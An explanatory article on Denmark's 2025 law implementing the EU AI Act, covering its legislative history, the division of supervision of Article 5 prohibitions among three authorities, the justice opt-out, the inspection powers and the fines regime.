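# Denmark's 2025 law implementing the EU AI Act and its supervisory authorities

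## Why the AI Act needed a Danish law, and how it was passed

Denmark's Act no. 467 of 14 May 2025 ("the 2025 Act") lets Danish authorities enforce part of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common EU rules on artificial intelligence. The 2025 Act has thirteen sections and has been in force since 2 August 2025. Three bodies share supervision under it: the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which is part of the ministry responsible for digital affairs; the Data Protection Agency (Datatilsynet), which is the independent supervisor of data protection law; and the Court Administration (Domstolsstyrelsen), which administers the Danish courts.

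The 2025 Act covers only the parts of the AI Act that apply from February and August 2025, according to a government consultation letter of September 2025. In practice, these parts mostly concern the uses of AI that the EU has banned. The 2025 Act does not apply in Greenland or the Faroe Islands, which belong to the Danish realm but, according to Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*, not to the EU.

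### What the AI Act left to each state

An EU regulation applies in every member state without a national statute. Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) cites Article 288 of the EU treaty for this rule in a footnote. The Danish law reprints the whole AI Act as an annex, but only for convenience, according to the footnote.

So the bans bound Danish companies whatever Parliament did. But no Danish official had the power to act on a breach, and three articles of the AI Act leave enforcement arrangements to the member states. Article 28 concerns the notifying authority, the national body that approves and monitors the organisations that test and certify high-risk AI systems. Article 70 requires each state to designate at least one notifying authority and, as the law firm Horten's *New bill on designation of national competent authorities*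 (2025) also explains, at least one market surveillance authority. The latter checks whether AI systems and their users comply, and acts when they do not. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single point of contact, representing the country towards the public, the European Commission and other member states. Article 99 requires each state to set its own penalties.

A government can name a supervisory agency without a statute, but it needs one before the agency may enter a company's premises without a court order or a court may fine the company for a breach.

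The AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI that poses greater risks. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions from biometric data. Companies may sell and use high-risk AI systems, including software that screens job applicants or assesses bank customers' creditworthiness, but only under strict requirements. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and most everyday software carries few duties or none. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many different products.

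These layers were to take effect one after another. Vinther (2025), in *Implementering af AI-forordningen*, a presentation for the Agency for Digital Government, gave the original timetable. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, together with a duty on organisations to see that their staff understand the AI they use. The rules on general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Most of the rest, including the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, was due on 2 August 2026, and the duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I a year later. (The EU has since moved the Annex III date to 2 December 2027, as datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) reports.)

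The dates that mattered for the Danish bill were February 2025, when the AI Act's prohibitions began to apply, and August 2025, when its chapters on authorities and penalties did. Fagbevægelsens Hovedorganisation (FH), the Danish trade union confederation, objected that nobody would be able to enforce the bans for the first six months. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (Digitaliseringsministeriet) recorded this objection in its response to comments on the draft, *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2024). It replied that Article 113 of the AI Act fixes both dates and that anyone could take a case about a prohibited system to the courts in the meantime. The ministry was right about the law, but this would not have helped employees much. A worker who suspected an employer of using emotion recognition would have had to sue without an inspector to establish what the software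 did.

### The draft of November 2024 and its critics

The ministry consulted on a draft from 1 to 29 November 2024. Sixteen organisations and authorities responded. Many of them commented on high-risk systems, and the ministry set those comments aside for a later bill.

In its consultation response, *Høringssvar vedr. forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2024), the engineers' union IDA supported the choice of authorities, the fines and the power to inspect business premises without a court order. It noted that the Danish competition and consumer authority already had such powers.

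The most common complaint was that Digitaliseringsministeriet had named two market surveillance authorities, the Agency for Digital Government and the Data Protection Agency, without specifying in the draft which would supervise what. Danske Advokater (the association of law firms), the business organisations Dansk Industri and Dansk Erhverv, the regions and the Institute for Human Rights all asked for a clear division. The Data Protection Agency did too, because it could not tell from the draft what its own job would be. The Institute argued that authorities with such strong powers should have boundaries that people can see. The ministry agreed to divide the work, and the bill assigned each prohibition, by its letter in Article 5, to one of the two authorities. Danske Advokater had also wanted rules on how the two should coordinate, but the ministry refused to add them, saying that cooperation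 and clear guidance would be enough.

The critics got much less of what they wanted on independence. The Agency for Digital Government sits under a ministry, and Danske Advokater wanted it reorganised along the lines of the Data Protection Agency. The Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) went further and recommended giving the whole task to the Data Protection Agency. The Institute for Human Rights warned that, even with a formal requirement of independence, the agency would remain subordinate to its ministry in every other respect. The ministry answered that the required independence is functional, meaning that the government may not instruct the authorities in individual cases or influence their priorities. It added that the AI Act requires less independence than EU data protection law, under which a supervisory authority must choose and direct its own staff.

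The ministry concluded that section 3 of the bill sufficiently secured the authorities' independence. This is odd, because the section no longer contained the duty of independence that was in the draft. The draft section, as Danske Advokater quoted it in a letter published together with IDA's, required the authorities to work free of political interference and take no instructions from the government. Critics had called this too weak. In the bill that Parliament received, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), section 3 only bars appeals to any other administrative authority. The legal loss is small, because the duty of independence still binds Denmark directly through Article 70.

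F&P, the trade body for insurers and pension funds, opposed the bar on appeals and suggested an appeals board to give large and complex cases a second hearing. The ministry kept the bar, reasoning that an authority is not independent if its superiors can overturn its decisions. It added that anyone could still go to court under section 63 of the constitution. Dansk Erhverv and Dansk Industri opposed inspections without a court order, but the ministry kept these too and added a longer justification to the bill's explanatory remarks. IT-Branchen, the IT industry's association, feared that officials would demand "all information" from companies. The ministry replied that the draft already limited officials to information necessary for supervision.

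The Court Administration, which the draft did not name as a supervisory authority, asked to be added. It argued that section 3 of the constitution, which separates the powers of the state, barred any administrative body outside the courts from supervising how judges and court staff use AI. It proposed copying the arrangement in Danish data protection law. The ministry agreed and made it the third market surveillance authority, responsible for the courts' administrative use of AI. The courts rule on AI they use in judging cases.

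In the draft, which Folketinget has published, the Agency for Digital Government could make detailed rules on inspections on its own, while the Data Protection Agency could do so only after negotiating with it. The Data Protection Agency saw no reason for two equal authorities to have unequal powers, and the ministry removed these rule-making powers. The draft also let the authorities publish their decisions on every ban in Article 5, from letter (a) to letter (h). The bill omits (h), the ban on live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, probably because Denmark is exempt from EU rules on police and criminal justice cooperation.

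The Data Protection Agency and the Court Administration both objected that the new work would cost them money, and the Court Administration wrote that it could not do the work within its existing budget. Danske Advokater pointed out that the government was then planning to shrink the Data Protection Agency from 77 full-time posts in 2022 to 67 in 2028. The ministry responded by stating in the explanatory remarks that all three authorities would have expenses.

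The deletion of section 2(3) from the draft drew little notice but probably mattered more than any other. Finans Danmark, the banks' association, had asked whether the financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, would get a role, since Finanstilsynet had already announced that it expected to supervise high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Section 2(3) would have let the minister name it, or any other authority for high-risk systems, without returning to Parliament. Digitaliseringsministeriet replied that further authorities would come with the next bill, and struck the section to make clear that this bill dealt with prohibited practices. After that, every additional supervisor needed a new statute, and the bill that was to provide them lapsed at the election of March 2026.

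### From bill to Act

Caroline Stage Olsen, the Minister for Digital Affairs, introduced the bill as L 154 on 26 February 2025. In the accompanying written statement, *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Stage Olsen, 2025), she said its purpose was to create a framework for supervising prohibited AI. She announced that legislation on the rest of the AI Act would follow in the next parliamentary year.

After the first reading on 13 March, the bill went to the Committee on Digitalisation and IT, which discussed it at two meetings and put five written questions to the minister. In one, the committee's chair, Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen of the Socialist People's Party, returned to the argument about independence by asking whether any other EU country had given the supervision to a government agency. The reply, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 18. marts 2025*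 (2025), relied on what the Agency for Digital Government, whose own position was in dispute, had learned at a meeting of the EU's AI Board on 25 March. Most member states planned to use existing authorities, including agencies, and the AI Act allows them to choose any type of public body. This suggested that Denmark's choice was ordinary by European standards, but it did not address the concern about ministerial influence.

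On 30 April, the committee recommended adoption in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025), and no party recorded a dissent. The committee included members from the governing parties and from the opposition on both left and right. The four parties without a seat on it held only four of Parliament's 179 seats between them. The recommendation is good evidence that the bill was uncontroversial among the parties, though it is not a vote in the chamber.

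The committee endorsed the minister's two amendments, neither of which changed the bill's substance. One changed "the inspection" to "the inspection visit" in section 6, on help from the police. The other inserted the word "for" in section 9 to correct the grammar of a clause about suspending certification bodies. The statute's misspelling of the Court Administration's Danish name in section 2 went uncorrected. The ministry had made all the significant changes between the draft and the bill, and Parliament passed the bill almost word for word as Stage Olsen had introduced it.

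The bill had its second reading on 6 May, and its third reading was the first item on parliament's agenda for 8 May (Folketinget, 2025). Parliament adopted the bill that day, a date also given in *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary on the law. King Frederik X gave royal assent on 14 May, and the 2025 Act took effect on 2 August, the deadline for naming authorities under the AI Act.

### Whether Denmark was first

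PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* (2025) called Denmark the first member state to adopt national legislation implementing the AI Act. This seems right about legislation, and some of Denmark's neighbours acted a good deal later. Finland's Parliament approved its supplementary laws on 12 December 2025, according to Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 128/2025 rd* (2025). The German Bundestag passed its law in June 2026, making the Federal Network Agency the country's central market surveillance authority, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*.

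Malta named its supervisors before Denmark did. In the answer to Bech-Nielsen, dated 1 April 2025, Digitaliseringsministeriet relayed that Malta had already made a final decision on its market surveillance authorities, choosing its digital innovation authority and its data protection commission. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government knew of no other state that had done so. The agency was itself already Denmark's single point of contact before the country had a law, and the bill only put that role into statute.

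Denmark could move early partly because the ministry had postponed the larger task of deciding who would supervise banks, employers and manufacturers that use high-risk systems. The legislation was therefore not comprehensive, although PPC Land also called it that.

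## Which authority supervises which prohibition

Section 2 of the 2025 Act names the three authorities and divides the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act among them. Article 5 contained eight prohibitions, (a) to (h), when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The table summarizes each prohibition and lists the supervisor Folketinget chose for it.

| Article 5(1) | Prohibited practice | Danish supervisor |
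|---|---|---|
| (a) | Distorting people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, in ways likely to cause significant harm | Agency for Digital Government |
| (b) | Doing the same by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Agency for Digital Government |
| (c) | Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Agency for Digital Government |
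| (d) | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Data Protection Agency, outside police and criminal justice work |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or CCTV | Agency for Digital Government |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions at workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons | Agency for Digital Government |
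| (g) | Sorting people by race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, inferred from biometric data | Data Protection Agency, outside police and criminal justice work |
| (h) | Identifying people live and at a distance in public places for law enforcement, for instance by facial recognition | None, because the prohibition does not bind Denmark |

When a court uses the AI, the Court Administration or the court itself supervises its use instead of the authority listed in the table.

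Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025) explains that Article 5 bans particular uses of AI, so the same software can be lawful in one setting and prohibited in another. In its consultation letter, published together with IDA's, the union confederation FH gave the example of software that judges an employee's mood from their voice during conversations with customers. An employer who uses this software breaches Article 5(1)(f), but a company that ran similar software on the customers would not, because (f) covers only workplaces and educational institutions.

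The prohibitions bind providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. Either can be a public authority. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, private individuals' non-commercial use, and some use by foreign authorities that cooperate with the EU on law enforcement. It also does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, such as Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's example of a case-handling program that fills in letter templates on an employee's instructions.

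Digitaliseringsministeriet gave little reason for the division in the explanatory remarks to the bill, where it wrote that all three authorities had the necessary experience and insight. The Agency for Digital Government, not the Data Protection Agency, supervises (e) and (f), which concern faces and emotions, although both prohibitions involve personal data. Some companies will therefore have two supervisors for the same conduct. A firm that collects face images from the internet answers to the Agency for Digital Government under the AI Act and to the Data Protection Agency under data protection law, since the AI Act leaves the powers of data protection authorities unchanged. The 2025 Act has no rule on which authority should go first, because the ministry left coordination to them.

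Section 2 makes each authority a market surveillance authority only for its share of the prohibited practices. Section 4 requires the authorities to ensure compliance with the AI Act, the 2025 Act and any rules made under it. This duty has to be read with the limit in section 2, so it does not cover the whole AI Act.

### The justice opt-out

Protocol 22 to the EU treaties exempts Denmark from parts of the EU's cooperation on policing and criminal justice. The protocol also affects the AI Act, although the Act is mostly a law about the internal market.

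The EU adopted the AI Act under Article 114 (internal market) and Article 16 (protection of personal data) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under Article 2a of the protocol on Denmark's position, rules based on Article 16 do not bind Denmark where they concern member states' processing of personal data in police work and criminal justice. Recital 41 of the AI Act lists the affected provisions, and Digitaliseringsministeriet repeated the list in the explanatory remarks.

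Prohibition (h) does not apply in Denmark at all. Neither do paragraphs 2 to 6 of Article 5, which contain further rules on live biometric identification, or Article 26(10), which regulates identification from recorded material in criminal investigations. Danish police can therefore use live facial recognition without breaching the AI Act, and whether they may do so depends on Danish law. Prohibition (g) does not apply where the police or the criminal justice system sort people by biometric data, and (d) does not apply where they use software to predict crime.

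Suppose a company sells camera software that infers people's religion from their faces, and a shopping centre installs it to keep out visitors of a particular faith. Prohibition (g) applies in full, and the Data Protection Agency can act against both the shopping centre and the seller. Now suppose the police run the same software on footage of a demonstration as part of a criminal investigation. Prohibition (g) does not bind the police in this case, and the Data Protection Agency has no power under the 2025 Act to stop them. Stopping them would require some other rule, such as the Danish rules on how the police handle personal data.

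The seller's position in the second case is less clear. Recital 41 exempts the *use* of these systems, while Article 5 also prohibits putting them on the market. On that wording, a company that sold the software to the police could be in breach even though the police were not. One could also argue that selling the software to the police is lawful if they may lawfully use it.

A private company cannot invoke the recital's exemption from (d) for its own purposes, because the end of the recital limits the whole list to rules on member states' processing of personal data in police work and criminal justice. A company might still conclude that (d) does not apply to anyone in Denmark, because the recital's wording on (d) exempts the use of crime-prediction systems without mentioning the police, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen reproduced this wording in its guidance.

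Still, mainly police forces try to predict who will commit a crime, so (d) probably leaves little to supervise in Denmark. The Data Protection Agency is responsible for two of the eight prohibitions, but the opt-out limits what it can supervise under both. The Data Ethics Council wanted the agency to supervise everything, but the agency's role is even smaller than the table suggests.

The Ministry of Justice decides which systems the opt-out covers, according to the consultation response by Digitaliseringsministeriet. This is awkward because the ministry is responsible for both the police and the Data Protection Agency. It therefore has a say in how far an independent authority can look into the work of the ministry's own police force.

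### AI in the courts

Under the 2025 Act, the Court Administration supervises prohibited practices in the courts' administrative work, but not when a court is acting in its judicial capacity. If a court's management used software to read the emotions of its office staff, the Court Administration would handle the case under (f), and the Agency for Digital Government would have no role.

When a court uses AI in judging a case, that court decides whether the use is lawful. For example, it would decide whether a judge in a civil case could lawfully rely on a tool that scored the parties on their past social behaviour, which (c) may prohibit. A party can appeal the court's decision on the AI use to a higher court within four weeks of being notified. Some special courts have no higher court for ordinary appeals, so their decisions on AI go to the high court (landsret) for the district where the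 special court sits. In criminal cases, the court may have less to decide because Denmark's opt-out can make (d) and (g) inapplicable.

This arrangement protects judges from the executive, which is why the Court Administration asked for it, but it relies heavily on self-supervision. A court rules first on its own conduct, and there is outside review only if someone appeals. On the administrative side, the Court Administration could end up examining software it had bought for the courts, and the 2025 Act has no special rule for that.

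The Court Administration had also asked for the same arrangement for high-risk AI systems in the courts. The 2025 Act does not provide it, since its market surveillance covers only prohibited practices. In the same letter, the Court Administration thought it unlikely that supervision of general-purpose models by the EU's AI Office would threaten judicial independence, because developing a general language model is so far from what courts do. It still suggested that the Ministry of Justice look into the question.

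### Approving the organisations that certify AI

Under section 2, the Agency for Digital Government is also the single point of contact and the notifying authority. Alongside its role as single point of contact, it represents Denmark on the AI Board, where member states coordinate their application of the AI Act, according to a 2024 answer to Parliament by Marie Bjerre, then Minister for Digital Affairs (*Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 31. maj 2024*).

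Its role as notifying authority concerns conformity assessment, not the prohibitions. Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements. For some systems, an outside organisation has to test and certify the product. The organisation first applies to the notifying authority, which assesses whether it is competent and impartial. If it is, the authority designates it as a "notified body" and informs the Commission and the other member states. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the organisation no longer meets the requirements.

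Section 9 lets the Agency for Digital Government write the detailed rules for this procedure after negotiating with the minister. As an example, Digitaliseringsministeriet's explanatory remarks mention that the rules could require applicants to be accredited by DANAK, the Danish accreditation body, for the types of AI system they want to assess. Accreditation is a formal attestation that a testing organisation is fit for its task. The 2025 Act does not itself require DANAK accreditation.

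Section 9(2) also allows the agency to delegate the *assessment* of applicants to other public authorities or to private institutions. The statute's explanatory remarks instead describe a power to delegate their *designation*, which is the decision itself. The statutory text should prevail, so another body may assess applicants but the agency has to decide whether to designate them.

IT-Branchen worried that delegation would give private institutions access to companies' sensitive business information, which could affect competition. Digitaliseringsministeriet replied that existing EU rules require accreditation bodies to keep information confidential and work objectively. This is a reasonable answer if the task goes to an accreditation body such as DANAK. Section 9(2) refers more broadly to private institutions, although it ties the delegation to Article 28(2) of the AI Act, which concerns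 accreditation bodies.

### The dispute over independence

The dispute about the Agency for Digital Government's independence began well before the bill. On 23 May 2024, Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen asked how placing supervision in the agency could satisfy Article 70, which requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" to protect the objectivity of their work. She raised the matter again during the committee stage.

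Bjerre (2024) replied two weeks later, in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 23. maj 2024*, with two arguments. She first argued that only a few provisions of the AI Act require the same independence as data protection law. Her example was Article 74(8), under which states must assign supervision of certain high-risk AI systems to a data protection authority or another body appointed on the same conditions. These systems are used in law enforcement, border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes. She also argued that Article 70 should be read like the independence requirement in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which governs the supervision of ordinary products. Both laws follow the same EU model for product safety legislation.

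Digitaliseringsministeriet later answered that Article 70 requires only functional independence, basing this on the ban on government instructions. In the explanatory remarks to the bill, it added that an authority may still take orders from its ministry in its other work. It also wrote that it would place the supervision in an office of the agency that already carried out independent supervision under other EU laws, free from instructions. Section 3 serves the same purpose by barring appeals to other administrative bodies, so only the courts can review a decision.

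The ministry has the better argument on the text. Article 70 regulates how an authority exercises its powers, but does not require the authority to be outside a ministry or to choose its own staff. Article 74(8) is strong evidence that this was deliberate, because it requires the independence of a data protection authority for a handful of high-risk uses. There would have been little need for that if Article 70 already required it.

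The AI Act requires a supervisor as independent as a data protection authority for high-risk systems that the police may lawfully use, but not for practices that the EU bans as too dangerous. This difference is hard to defend in principle, and Denmark was free to set a higher standard than the Act's minimum.

The Data Ethics Council made the most searching objection in its letter, published with IDA's. It argued that real independence also requires protection against indirect pressure, and that the draft did not address managers who report to the minister on some matters but not others. A ban on instructions does not help much here, because a manager who depends on the minister for budgets and for the rest of the agency's work may know what the minister would prefer without being told.

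The Council did think the draft made it fairly clear that managers could follow professional standards, even against political wishes, without fearing for their jobs. But it was commenting on the draft's express duty of independence, which the ministry then removed from section 3. The ban on instructions now appears only in the explanatory remarks, as an interpretation of Article 70, and not in the 2025 Act itself. Danish courts give such remarks considerable weight, so the ban still has legal effect.

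The Institute for Human Rights was more cautious than the Council. It worried about subordination but did not claim that the arrangement breached Article 70. It was concerned about whether the ministries would respect the authorities' independence in practice, which only experience can show.

The Data Protection Agency complained about its own position but did not question the other agency's independence. It warned that without new funds, the extra work would affect its case-handling times and the quality of its other statutory tasks. Independence also depends on funding, because an authority that cannot afford to open cases cannot exercise its powers, even if no one is allowed to instruct it. Article 70(3) requires states to give the authorities adequate resources and to review their needs every year.

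The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, sometimes supports those who want AI supervision moved to such authorities. Danske Regioner, the association of the Danish regions, said in the consultation that the Board had recommended that data protection authorities supervise the high-risk systems in Annex III. That recommendation does not show that the Board objected to a government agency supervising prohibited practices.

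Danish data protection law guarantees the Data Protection Agency full independence in its functions, and EU law gives it control over its own staff. The Agency for Digital Government has neither guarantee, though both agencies belong to ministries.

The difference would matter most in a case against the government itself. Article 5 binds public authorities, so the Agency for Digital Government could have to investigate a ministry for scoring citizens under (c), or even its own parent ministry (by July 2026, the Ministry of Research, Education and Digital Affairs). The ministry could not lawfully give the agency instructions in such a case, and Digitaliseringsministeriet noted that ordinary Danish conflict-of-interest rules would also apply. Those rules can keep a biased official off the case, but the agency would still be investigating the ministry that controls the rest of its work.

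## Inspections, orders and fines

Sections 5 to 8 of the 2025 Act set out what the authorities may do when they suspect a prohibited practice, and sections 10 and 11 cover punishment. Such a suspicion could arise, for example, if the Agency for Digital Government hears that a call centre may be using software that infers its employees' moods from their voices, which prohibition (f) bans.

Most of the agency's powers come from product safety law. Digitaliseringsministeriet modelled them on the minimum powers in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which the authorities would have needed for AI systems by August 2026 anyway. The ministry had to write them into a new law because the Danish statute on product supervision does not cover products under the AI Act.

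### Demands for information

The agency would normally begin by writing to the call centre. Under section 5, it can demand all the information it needs from anyone who provides an AI system, uses one professionally, imports or distributes one, builds one into a product, or represents a foreign provider. It could ask the call centre for technical specifications, documents and access to the software, and ask the supplier who else has bought it. The ministry removed people affected by AI systems from section 5 after the consultation, so the agency cannot use it to require the call centre's employees to give information.

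The authorities can also demand information to find out whether a matter falls within their remit, so a company may have to answer even if its AI is legal. The Danish Business Authority, which assessed the bill's burden on companies, said this would cost some of them money. It put the total below DKK 4 million, too little to require a closer estimate.

Each demand for information must be proportionate. According to the explanatory remarks, the information must be relevant to the check and available to the company, and the authority must protect trade secrets and source code.

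Once there is a concrete suspicion that information would show that someone has committed an offence, the authority can no longer demand it from that person and has to leave the case to the police. The ministry based this limit, which protects the right not to incriminate oneself, on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and section 10 of *retssikkerhedsloven*, the Danish act on legal safeguards when authorities use coercive powers.

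This limit can apply early in a case because breaching Article 5 is a criminal offence in Denmark. While the agency is still unsure what the call centre's software does, it can require the call centre to explain it. The same demand may be unlawful if a former employee has already sent the agency screenshots of the mood scores.

### Visits without a court order

If the answers do not settle the matter, the agency can visit the call centre. Under section 6, officials who show identification can enter all business premises at any time, without a court order, when necessary to check compliance. Business premises include offices, back rooms, warehouses and outdoor areas. The section does not widen access to private people's premises.

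The word "necessary" is the only real limit in section 6 itself. Digitaliseringsministeriet put the rest in the explanatory remarks:

- Officials must first try to get the information under section 5, unless that would defeat the purpose of the check.
- They must conclude, in the specific case, that less intrusive means would not work.
- They must announce the visit unless evidence could disappear as a result.
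- They must document every visit.

The ministry said an unannounced visit would be justified, for example, if an authority believed that a provider was deliberately offering a prohibited system and probably kept evidence of it on the premises. Press coverage could be enough to support that belief.

This example is hard to reconcile with the right not to incriminate oneself. Officials who believe a provider is deliberately breaking the law are close to having a concrete suspicion, and once they have one, the police would handle any demand for information instead. Unannounced visits are therefore probably most useful in the narrow range of cases where the agency has reason to fear that evidence will disappear but does not yet have a concrete suspicion against anyone.

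The ministry argued against requiring a court order for inspections because applying for one takes resources and delays the check, and because the prospect of a visit deters companies from using prohibited AI. It also argued that a court order would be a mere formality, since access is necessary for effective supervision. That last argument assumes that each visit is necessary, which is what a judge would have to decide. The EU's market surveillance regulation gives the ministry some support because it requires a power to inspect without notice, but inspectors with a court order can also arrive unannounced.

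According to Digitaliseringsministeriet's record of the consultation, Dansk Erhverv called the power disproportionate and wanted a court order to be required by default. Danske Advokater found it highly intrusive and asked the Minister of Justice to set a framework for its use. Dansk Industri argued that section 72 of the constitution required a court order.

The constitutional objection is the weakest of these. Section 72 of the constitution requires a court order for searches unless a statute makes a specific exception, and section 6 of the act is such an exception. The ministry did not make this point. It referred Dansk Industri to its reply on proportionality to ATP, the Danish pension institution. Danske Advokater did not get the framework it had requested either.

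The ministry also wrote that companies can complain about a visit. Because administrative appeals are barred, this probably means complaining to the authority that made the visit or going to court.

### Technical tests on site

During a visit, officials can test the AI system on site. At the call centre, they could examine the software's data and algorithms to see whether it infers emotions, an example also used in the explanatory remarks. On-site testing helps when a company's dataset is too large for the authority to receive and test on its own equipment.

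The authority can bring independent experts, as long as at least one of its employees accompanies them. A competitor of the company does not count as independent. If very few people understand the technology, the authority has to weigh its need for an expert against the protection of the company's trade secrets.

The police can help if a company refuses to let officials in, and can use force if necessary. A company also risks a fine if it withholds passwords or encrypts its files so that officials cannot read them.

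### Orders, temporary bans and publication

If the agency finds that the software breaches (f), it can use section 8 to order the call centre to comply. During the investigation, it can temporarily ban anyone from supplying, marketing, exhibiting or otherwise making available an AI system that may pose a risk. The ministry reserved such bans for systems that may be prohibited under (a) to (g) and that the authority presumes to be dangerous, so minor administrative errors do not justify one. A ban may last only as long as the investigation requires.

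A temporary ban works better against the software's supplier than against the call centre. Section 8 covers making a system available but does not mention using one. Digitaliseringsministeriet's explanatory remarks are inconsistent, justifying bans in one part by the danger of leaving a system in use and in another by the danger of leaving it on the market. Section 8 allows bans against deployers, so it arguably covers use as well. But breaking a ban is a criminal offence, and a court may be reluctant to convict an employer on an extended reading of the text. The agency could immediately stop the supplier from selling the software, while the call centre's employees might have to wait for a final decision.

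Section 7 allows the authorities to publish their decisions on prohibited practices. They can include the company's name and information about possible offences, for example where consumers need it to protect their interests. The authority must weigh the interests in each case and may not publish if the harm to the company would be disproportionate to the public benefit. It must also leave out trade secrets.

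The union confederation Akademikerne wanted cases published so that people could follow how the authorities apply the rules. Section 7 allows publication but does not require it, and the ministry ruled out systematic publication. This is a drawback with a new law, because other companies would learn a good deal from reasoned decisions, including those that find a system lawful.

### Offences and the route to a fine

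The agency cannot itself fine the call centre. Article 99(9) of the AI Act lets member states leave fines to their courts, and Denmark has done so by making breaches criminal offences. The agency reports the company to the police and includes its assessment of the case and of a suitable fine. If the company contests the fine, the courts decide.

In section 10, Folketinget made five kinds of conduct punishable by a fine:

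1. breaching prohibitions (a) to (g) in Article 5(1);
2. giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a national authority or a notified body;
3. failing to meet a demand for information under section 5, or keeping officials out of business premises;
4. obstructing technical tests;
5. failing to comply with an order or a temporary ban.

The 2025 Act sets no fines for breaches of the AI Act's other duties. If another law provides a heavier penalty for the same conduct, that law applies instead. For example, the Criminal Code's provisions on false statements to public authorities may apply to someone who lies to an inspector.

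The limitation period is five years, instead of the two that ordinarily apply to offences carrying at most a year in prison. The ministry chose the longer period because it expected some cases to be large and complex, and Forbrugerrådet Tænk, the consumer council, welcomed it for the same reason. Conduct before 2 August 2025 cannot lead to a fine.

### How large the fines can be

The 2025 Act does not set amounts for fines. The maximum fines come from Article 99 of the AI Act, which gives both a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups.

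| Offence | Ceiling in Article 99 | Large company, turnover EUR 1 billion | Small company, turnover EUR 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover | EUR 70 million | EUR 700,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | EUR 7.5 million or 1% of turnover | EUR 10 million | EUR 100,000 |

A large company's maximum fine is the percentage of its turnover if turnover exceeds EUR 500 million for prohibited practices, or EUR 750 million for misleading information. Below those levels, the maximum is the fixed sum. A small company's maximum is in practice always the percentage.

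Article 99, the 2025 Act and the explanatory remarks set no specific maximum fine for the other three offences. This could matter if a company has something to hide, because a misleading answer carries a fine of up to 1% of turnover or more, while the fine for refusing to answer can't be known in advance.

Actual fines may be far below the ceilings. The courts have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what the company gained from it, and whether the company reported it. Dansk Industri complained that there was no case law showing how these factors would translate into amounts. The ministry replied by pointing to the list of factors in Article 99(7), which does not explain how they determine the amounts.

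### Fining public authorities

Article 99(8) of the AI Act lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined. Denmark applies section 27(2) of its Criminal Code, under which state and municipal bodies are criminally liable only for activities comparable to those of a private business. Digitaliseringsministeriet confirmed that these bodies cannot be fined for what they do when exercising public authority, although the officials responsible may be personally liable.

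A municipality that monitored employees' moods in its own call centre could therefore probably face a fine, much like a private employer. It could not be fined for scoring citizens on their behaviour and cutting their benefits as a result, even if this breached prohibition (c). Social scoring by the state is one of the uses of AI that people most associate with the ban. The Agency for Digital Government could still order the municipality to stop, but the same rule would probably also protect it from a fine for ignoring the order.

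### Fixed-penalty notices

Section 11 allows the minister for digital affairs, after negotiating with the minister of justice, to let the authorities settle simple cases without a trial. The authority would send the company a fixed-penalty notice. If the company admitted the offence and paid on time, the case would end, but it would count as a conviction if the company offended again. If the company refused, the authority would report it to the police.

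Dansk Industri wanted section 11 deleted. Dansk Erhverv argued that fine notices belong only in areas where the courts have established a practice, and that the courts should be involved whenever an authority proposes a fine. Akademikerne supported the option of settling cases without a trial when the offender admits the violation.

Digitaliseringsministeriet replied that the authorities could not yet issue any notices. Clear case law would have to come first, and even then notices would be available only for obvious, uniform breaches with a settled level of fine. No rules allowing notices appear to exist so far. The first cases that lead to a fine will therefore have to go through the police, probably slowly, before the authorities can use notices instead. Few breaches of Article 5 will ever be simple enough for a notice, because most of the prohibitions depend on what a system infers or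 how it affects people. A missed deadline for supplying information is a more likely candidate.

### Guidance on the prohibitions

The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) has published a main guide to Article 5 and accompanying guides to the individual prohibitions. In the main guide, the agency said the aim was clearer rules on when using an AI system becomes illegal.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's one-page summary, *Forbudt brug af AI*, explains that the ban on inferring emotions covers those inferred from biometric data such as voices or facial expressions. Joy, grief and embarrassment count as emotions. Tiredness and pain are physical states, so a system that detects whether a driver is falling asleep is not covered. The agency justified the ban by saying that AI cannot reliably infer emotions from data and by citing the risk of surveillance and discrimination.

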